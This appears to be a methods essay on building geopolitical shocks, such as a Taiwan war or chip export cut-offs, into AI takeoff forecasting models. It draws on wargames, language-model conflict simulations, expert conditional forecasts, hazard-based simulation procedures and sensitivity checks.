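Wargames put people in situations that haven't happened yet. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of "Day After" games for policymakers, industry leaders and academics to prepare them for disruption caused by advanced AI. Its Stability project studies how competition over AI affects crises, including those between the US and China.

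A wargame that begins with a disruption is better evidence about contagion than about the rate of first shocks, because it shows how people respond to a disruption but not how often disruptions happen. If players retaliate in 30 of 100 games, a modeller can use that result as a rough starting point for the branching ratio.

Figures taken from wargames partly reflect the games' rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out a race for advanced AI. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. A modeller who counted invasions across many such sessions would partly be measuring the moderators' beliefs. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson,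 2026) adds that games give players a strong bias towards action, whereas real governments often do nothing.

### Language models as players

Language models can play hundreds of games in the time that people need for one. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with four models. In each period, every player chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome was to attack a peaceful opponent, and the worst was to be the peaceful opponent. Games lasted at most ten periods, but in the basic version the players didn't know this. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time:

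| Version | Games ending in war, out of 80 | Wars in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 | 51 |
| Three players | 65 | 59 |
| Two players who know the game has ten periods | 80 | 60 |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 34 | 33 |

In the basic version, the chance of war was 64% in the first period, 3% in the second and zero after that. This drop is weak evidence that getting through the first period makes rivals safer, because nothing in the game changes between periods. Neither side gains on the other or becomes easier to attack, so any reason to attack exists from the start. Much of the apparent safety after the first period comes from the games played by Anthropic's Sonnet, which never attacked, while the other three models had wars in 52 of 60 games.

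The periods in these games don't correspond to any length of real time. A 64% chance of war in a period is a rate of about one war per period, which could mean one a day or one a decade, so the games can't calibrate the timing of a real hazard. Comparisons between versions of the game are more useful. They suggest that a third rival raises the risk of war and that communication lowers it, though Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states.

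Other simulations also show that results depend heavily on the game's design. In Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*, three models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's wins fell from every game without a deadline to a third of those with one. League and Dawson's players avoided war in a border dispute, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side also had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, but the change is large enough to make any escalation rate from such games suspect.

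More runs would not solve this problem. League and Dawson point out in their War on the Rocks essay that many runs of one setup measure that model precisely. The real hazard could still be quite different. Making the players more realistic can also build the result into the setup. NSI Cyber and Tech Center's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) tests an AI opponent in an Arctic crisis and describes such opponents as having modelled "escalation thresholds". If the designers choose the thresholds, they partly choose when the opponent escalates.

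Simulations are still useful for finding actions a modeller forgot and for checking whether an assumed chain of events makes sense. They should probably not influence the baseline rate.

### Correlation, anchoring and shared scenarios

A conditional forecast reflects both what the condition would cause and what else is likely to be true if it occurs. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters gave a 10% chance that an attack will destroy Taiwanese chip wafers if China has launched a cyberattack on Taiwan's grid by 2030, and a 1.1% chance if it hasn't. A cyberattack on the grid would mostly be a sign that a war had begun, so these forecasts don't imply that protecting the grid would make the chip factories nine times safer.

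Questions about AI have the same flaw. Suppose rivalry between two states is equally likely to be intense or mild. Intense rivalry gives a 60% chance of fast AI progress and a 20% chance of an attack, while mild rivalry gives 20% and 4%. AI progress has no effect on attacks. A well-informed expert would still give a 16% chance of an attack if progress is fast and 9% if it is slow. These answers are fine for predicting attacks, but a modeller who used them to estimate the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that it makes an attack less likely. It is better to ask about a change with an outside cause, such as "Suppose an unexpected technical discovery brings this system forward by two years, with relations between the governments as they are now."

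Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. In one pair of questions, Metaculus users forecast that Taiwan's stock index would end 2026 at 16,600 if China had invaded and at 26,500 if it hadn't. China did not invade, so the site annulled the first question. Experts who are good at ordinary forecasts may be poor at conditional ones, and nobody can tell this from their scores.

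Experts can give sound conditional probabilities that a modeller then combines badly. A reader of the forecast *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that it multiplied the probabilities of events that tend to happen together. The reply was that each probability already assumed the earlier steps had happened, and that the 46% for chip production would otherwise have been much lower. A model of a chain of shocks also needs conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a panic given the export cut-off that preceded it.

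Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already heard. For Taiwan, that number is often 2027. The date concerns military readiness, and Liu's *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (2026) argues that treating it as a countdown has caused unnecessary panic. Other dates have passed without an invasion. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists an American admiral who thought in 2022 that an invasion could come that year or the next, and a former national security adviser who warned in 2021 that one could come within two years, then repeated the warning in 2023. A modeller can check for anchoring by asking half the experts about 2027 and half about 2029, then comparing the yearly rates implied by their answers.

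Consulting more experts helps little if they all have the same story in mind. If the errors of $N$ experts have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as informative as

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent opinions. With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.9. If the modeller instead treated each expert as 20 years of data, the prior would count as 400 years, and five quiet years would lower a mean of 0.1 only to 0.099.

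In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) recounts how an American military analyst used a language model in spring 2026 to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. This differs from the usual shared story, in which a state falls behind in AI and attacks the leader, because nobody was trying to stop a rival's AI. The risk came from how the military used AI, which neither the capability level nor the perceived lead measures well.

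One remedy is to make experts consider several scenarios before they give any numbers. For their AI Pathways workshop, Metaculus and the non-profit Future of Life Institute began with four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in the speed of takeoff and how much labs and countries cooperated.

Experts may go on disagreeing for years. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a gap of 22.7 percentage points between the probabilities that typical sceptics and typical worriers gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100. FRI expected that learning the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would close only about 1.2 points of that gap. Averaging the parameters of such experts hides the danger that some of them see. If one expert's slope is 0 and another's is 1.5, using the average slope multiplies the rate by 20 over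 four orders of magnitude, while averaging their two rates gives a rise of about 200-fold. The modeller should keep each expert's curve separate and show how far the results differ.

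## Running the shock process inside a takeoff model

After choosing a hazard function, a contagion rule and parameters, the modeller has to run them together with the takeoff model. The program simulates thousands of paths, one at a time.

### The procedure

1. Draw the uncertain parameters for this run. Set the starting capability, the extra risk left over from past shocks and, if the model has regimes, the current regime.
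2. Draw a random number $u$ from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and set the cumulative hazard to zero.
3. Advance capability by a short time step with the takeoff model's own equations. If developers respond to danger, their rule for racing or pacing sets the growth rate here.
4. Update the variables that drive the hazard (capability level, growth rate or perceived lead) and let the extra risk fade.
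5. Compute the hazard rate and add the rate times the length of the step to the cumulative hazard. If the total is still below $u$, go back to step 3.
6. When the total reaches $u$, a shock happens. Choose its type in proportion to each type's share of the hazard rate, draw its size, and apply the damage to compute, labour or software.
7. Add the new extra risk or change the regime, then go back to step 2.
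8. Stop at a fixed date, and record when each capability level arrived and when each shock happened.

The draw in step 2 uses the inversion method. It works because an exponential random number with mean 1 exceeds any value $\Lambda$ with probability $e^{-\Lambda}$, which is also the chance of getting through a cumulative hazard of $\Lambda$ without a shock. *Automated Techniques for Efficient Sampling of Piecewise-Deterministic Markov Processes* (2024) points out that the integral for the cumulative hazard usually has no formula. This matters little in a takeoff model, because the program already solves differential equations numerically and can treat the cumulative hazard as one more.

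The same loop can simulate random regime changes by treating them as another type of event with its own rate. *Stochastic compliance/evasion dynamics in tax models* (2026) has two kinds of jump, audits and imitation, and simulates both from their combined rate.

### The mathematical class

Models of this kind are piecewise-deterministic Markov processes. Davis (1984), in *Optimization of piecewise-deterministic Markov models*, described them as a mixture of deterministic motion and random jumps. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. Three ingredients define such a process, as Lemaire, Thieullen and Thomas (2016), in *Exact simulation of the jump times*, set out:

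- a flow, which says how the state moves between jumps (here, the takeoff model)
- a jump rate that depends on the state (the hazard function)
- a rule for where the state lands after a jump (the damage and the extra risk)

Biologists use the same class to model bacterial growth and the electrical activity of neurons. Its main benefit for an AI modeller is that the simulation methods already exist, so the modeller only has to supply the three ingredients.

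Davis also allowed jumps that are certain to happen when the process reaches a boundary. One example is a treaty that halts training at a given capability level. Another is the end of a temporary slowdown. If a shock halves growth for a year, capability and extra risk no longer describe the state fully, because future growth also depends on how much of that year is left. The modeller has to add a countdown to the state, and growth returns to normal when the countdown reaches zero.

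### One path worked by hand

All the numbers here are illustrative. Capability $x$ starts at 0 and grows by 1 OOM a year, and the baseline hazard rate is $0.02\,e^{0.8x}$ a year. Each shock halves growth for one year. It also has a branching ratio of 0.5 and a memory time of six months, so it immediately adds 1 to the yearly hazard rate.

The first draw is 0.1. The first shock comes when the cumulative hazard reaches that value:

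$$0.025\,(e^{0.8t} - 1) = 0.1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 5}{0.8} \approx 2.0 \text{ years}$$

Capability is then about 2.0 OOM and the baseline rate is 0.1 a year. The shock lifts the total rate to 1.1 a year. Growth falls to 0.5 OOM a year, so the baseline climbs half as fast.

The second draw is 0.4. The second shock comes $s$ years after the first, where

$$0.25\,(e^{0.4s} - 1) + 0.5\,(1 - e^{-2s}) = 0.4, \qquad s \approx 0.56 \text{ years}$$

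The first term comes from the baseline and the second from contagion. At that moment the extra risk from the first shock makes up 72% of the hazard rate, so there is a 72% chance that the first shock triggered the second.

Without contagion, the same draw would give a much longer wait of 2.1 years before the second shock. The baseline contributes only 0.12 during the slow year, which leaves 0.28 of the draw. Growth then returns to 1 OOM a year, and the baseline takes another 1.1 years to supply the rest. The program keeps the unused part of the draw when growth changes and makes a new draw only after a shock.

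The second shock arrives during the first slowdown, so the modeller needs a rule for overlaps. If the second shock restarts the year of slow growth and no third shock occurs, capability reaches 3 OOM after 3.8 years, compared with 3.0 years on an undisturbed path. The cumulative hazard up to 3.8 years is 0.80, so a third draw of 1.2, for example, would rule out a third shock before then. If the second shock instead halved the already halved growth until the first slowdown ended, capability would reach 3 OOM after 3.9 years.

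### Thinning

Thinning avoids the integral. The program sets a ceiling that the hazard rate can't exceed, draws candidate shocks at that constant rate, and keeps each one with a probability equal to the true rate divided by the ceiling. *Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes for Bayesian Inference of PDE Coefficients* (2026) recommends thinning when the integral is hard to compute or invert, and notes that rejected candidates waste a lot of time if each evaluation of the rate is slow.

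A single ceiling for the whole simulation wastes a lot of work if the hazard is growing. Over six undisturbed years in the worked example, the baseline rate rises from 0.02 to 2.4 a year. With a fixed ceiling of 2.4, the program keeps about one candidate in five, but if it sets a new ceiling every three months, it keeps about 91%. The lecture notes *Temporal Point Processes and the Conditional Intensity Function* (2018) describe this version, in which the ceiling has to hold only over a chosen look-ahead period. Lemaire and colleagues tested progressively tighter ceilings on neuron models. Resetting the ceiling after each jump halved the computing time, and also adjusting it to follow the rate between jumps halved the time again.

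Standard Hawkes code, such as the algorithm of Morariu-Patrichi and Pakkanen, uses the current rate as the ceiling when generating candidate shocks. If the baseline rises between shocks, as in a takeoff, the code accepts every candidate but generates far too few. Starting from capability 0, it would give a 6% chance of a shock within three years instead of 22%, with no error message. The ceiling should be the highest baseline in the look-ahead period plus the current extra risk from past shocks, as in *Efficient Simulation of Hawkes Processes using their Affine Volterra Structure* (2025).

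Inversion is probably the better choice for most takeoff models. It needs no ceiling, and it uses one draw per shock, which makes it easy to compare two policies. If the simulations of both policies use the same list of draws, the differences between them come from the policies and not from luck.

### Passing a shock on to capability

The worked example assumed that a shock halves growth. In a real model, the shock damages something more specific, and the takeoff equations determine the effect on capability.

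In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a simple rule for a lasting slowdown in compute growth. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which they assume is determined by training compute and algorithms. They also assume that algorithmic progress depends only on compute for experiments. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the time horizon. They apply this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown.

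The rule suits an export ban lasting years better than a strike whose effects last weeks, because it leaves out the time that algorithms and training runs take to respond. It also rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, because under it AI researchers can't compensate for missing compute.

An appendix by Whitfill and colleagues adds human researchers to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms and training compute normally contribute equally to capability growth, and that compute and labour contribute equally to algorithmic progress. If a shock halves the growth of compute but the number of researchers keeps growing at the old rate, capability growth falls to about 63% of its former value rather than 50%.

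Many simulations can't represent a shock to people or ideas. In METR's model, human labour is a fixed input series and software efficiency can't fall. A modeller who lets shocks act only on compute assumes that a government can't draft researchers, that staff won't leave a country at war and that a saboteur can't corrupt a codebase. Every type of shock then produces the same shape of delay. With exponents inside METR's ranges (0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute), losing half the staff would immediately slow software progress by 13%, and losing half the compute would slow it by 38%, before counting the effect on automation, so leaving out labour may be tolerable for small losses. Modelling the theft or destruction of algorithms, however, requires changing $S$ directly.

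A shock can also lead to a response that offsets part of the damage. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post with a short simulation, assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips 18-fold and that the US government then gives the leading company its rivals' chips, multiplying that company's compute by 2.5. The post fixes the invasion date at either March or November 2026. Fixed dates work well for testing the damage rule, but they give no probabilities, and the invasion can't come sooner in runs where AI advances faster.

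### What to report

The main output is the distribution of arrival dates for a given capability level. Percentiles are safer than an average, because a few very late runs can pull the average much later. In December 2025, for example, Lifland's forecast for fully automated coding had a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085 (AI Futures Project). The share of paths that don't reach the level before the simulation ends also belongs in the results, because dropping them makes the capability seem to arrive earlier.

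Shocks can leave the median time unchanged. In the worked model, 78% of paths reach 3 OOM without a shock, all in exactly 3.0 years, so the median is 3.0 years with or without shocks. The 90th percentile is 3.5 years, and about 7% of paths take longer than that. METR plots 40 trajectories of its model, but 40 paths from the worked model would include only about nine with a shock and three that take longer than 3.5 years, too few to describe either group.

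Measuring clustering requires the number of shocks per path and the gaps between them. Of the paths that have a shock before 3 OOM, about 43% have at least one more before that point, compared with about 16% without contagion. The program can also record which shocks came from outside and which were triggered by earlier ones. Laub and colleagues mention an exact method for exponential kernels, which amounts to drawing one waiting time for the baseline and another for the extra risk, then taking the shorter. The shock was triggered if the shorter time is the one for the extra risk.

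Charts of percentile bands can mislead here because they smooth thousands of sudden drops into a gentle curve that no individual path follows. The research group EleutherAI plots a median line and an 85% band for its simulations of uncooperative AI labour, and also checks whether individual trajectories stay below a 10% threshold. The second check is the important one for shocks, so a modeller should plot some individual paths and count how many cross the relevant threshold.

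Results conditional on survival, meaning on no shock before the milestone, are useful but easy to misread. It is tempting to treat the undisturbed paths as a picture of AI progress without shocks. They are a biased sample, because some kinds of path are more likely to escape a shock. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 1 or 3 OOM a year, and the first shock delays the 3 OOM milestone by two years, with no further shocks. The average number of years to the milestone is then:

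| Paths included | Hazard $0.02\,e^{0.8x}$ | Hazard $0.08\,g^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All paths, shocks switched off | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Only paths that had no shock | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| All paths, shocks included | 2.3 | 2.7 |

With the first hazard, fast paths are more likely to avoid a shock, so the surviving paths arrive earlier than the takeoff model alone would predict. With the second, the surviving paths are mostly slow. Forecasts that assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, as the AI Futures Project's now do, correspond to the first row. The modeller gets that figure by turning shocks off, not by selecting the paths that happen to avoid them.

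Results for the opposite condition, in which a war does happen, are also worth reporting. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* calls for forecasts of AI progress in that case, and a simulation with shocks already contains them. The modeller only has to select the paths with a war and report their AI arrival dates and the state of AI when the war began.

### Sensitivity analysis

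Sensitivity analysis for shocks should start by changing the shape of the functions, which can matter much more than the usual changes to one number at a time. METR found that the parameter controlling whether time horizon growth speeds up in the AI Futures Model could by itself move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. Most parameters in METR's own model had only modest effects.

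The AI Futures Project now forecasts that date with three methods, based on coding time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three forecasts agree closely, and the project combines them in a weighted average. A modeller can likewise take several hazard functions that fit the record to date about equally well and run each on the same capability paths with the same random draws. If the functions disagree about whether a policy helps, however, it is better to report the point at which the conclusion reverses than to average the results.

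A modeller might ask whether a one-year pause at 2 OOM would lower the chance of a shock before 3 OOM. The pause is intended to give companies time to protect their data centres, which would reduce all later hazard by some fraction. If the hazard is proportional to growth, it is zero during the pause, so any protection makes the pause worthwhile. If the hazard is $0.02\,e^{0.8x}$, the pause adds 0.099 to the cumulative hazard, while the passage from 2 to 3 OOM carries 0.152. The pause then lowers the chance of a shock only if the protection removes more than 65% of the later hazard. If the modeller counts shocks up to 4 OOM, the later hazard is 0.49 and the threshold drops to 20%. These thresholds are more informative than a single estimate of the pause's effect, because readers can compare them with their own view of how much a year of preparation would achieve.

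It makes sense to vary the coefficients only after this. The results will then spread because of both ignorance about the parameters and luck in when shocks happen. These two sources should stay separate, because better evidence could reduce only the first. Running each set of parameters with many different lists of random draws shows how much of the spread comes from each source.

### Errors and their symptoms

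The growth trend may already include the effect of past shocks. A modeller who measures growth over a decade of export controls, chip shortages and funding scares, then adds simulated shocks, subtracts their effect twice. Suppose shocks came at a rate of 0.1 a year and each set progress back by 0.5 OOM. They slowed growth by an average of 0.05 OOM a year, so an observed trend of 1 OOM a year implies undisturbed growth of 1.05. Starting the simulation in the past exposes the error, because the average simulated path falls short of what happened, here by 0.5 OOM after ten years. METR thinks it is probably not feasible to test its automation model on earlier data, since AI did little AI research before 2025, but a modeller can still run this check on compute alone. A forecaster can also count shocks twice by including them in the model and then pushing back the final dates to allow for war.

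Runaway event rates can make the program very slow, or make the average number of shocks keep jumping as more runs are added. The hazard in the worked example reaches 60 shocks a year at 10 OOM, even before any contagion. Stopping each run after, say, 20 shocks hides the problem without solving it. It is better to cap the hazard rate, or to set a point after which attacks can no longer reach the leader.

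Time steps that are too coarse miss the most dangerous period. With yearly steps and the rate at the start of each year, the worked example gives a 15% chance of a shock before 3 OOM instead of 22%, while monthly steps give almost the right answer. Coarse steps also overstate contagion. A yearly step holds the extra risk of 1 a year constant for the whole year, which adds 1.0 to the cumulative hazard instead of the correct 0.43. Accelerating takeoffs need even finer steps. In Gan's scenario, AI takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and about three months to cover the second, so a quarterly step could cover half the scale in a single step. Halving the step and comparing the results shows whether it is short enough.

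Takeoff equations can also become numerically unstable where the hazard is highest. METR cuts off its trajectories at 99.9999% automation to keep the calculation stable. If a modeller adds shocks to such a model and stops counting them at the cut-off, the estimated share of paths without a shock will be too high for any later date.

Epoch AI advises users of *GATE* to change the parameters very slightly and see whether the results change a lot, which would suggest a numerical fault. The same check works in a model with shocks if it is applied to averages over thousands of paths, which should barely change. A single path can legitimately change a lot, because a shock that came just after a milestone may now come just before it.
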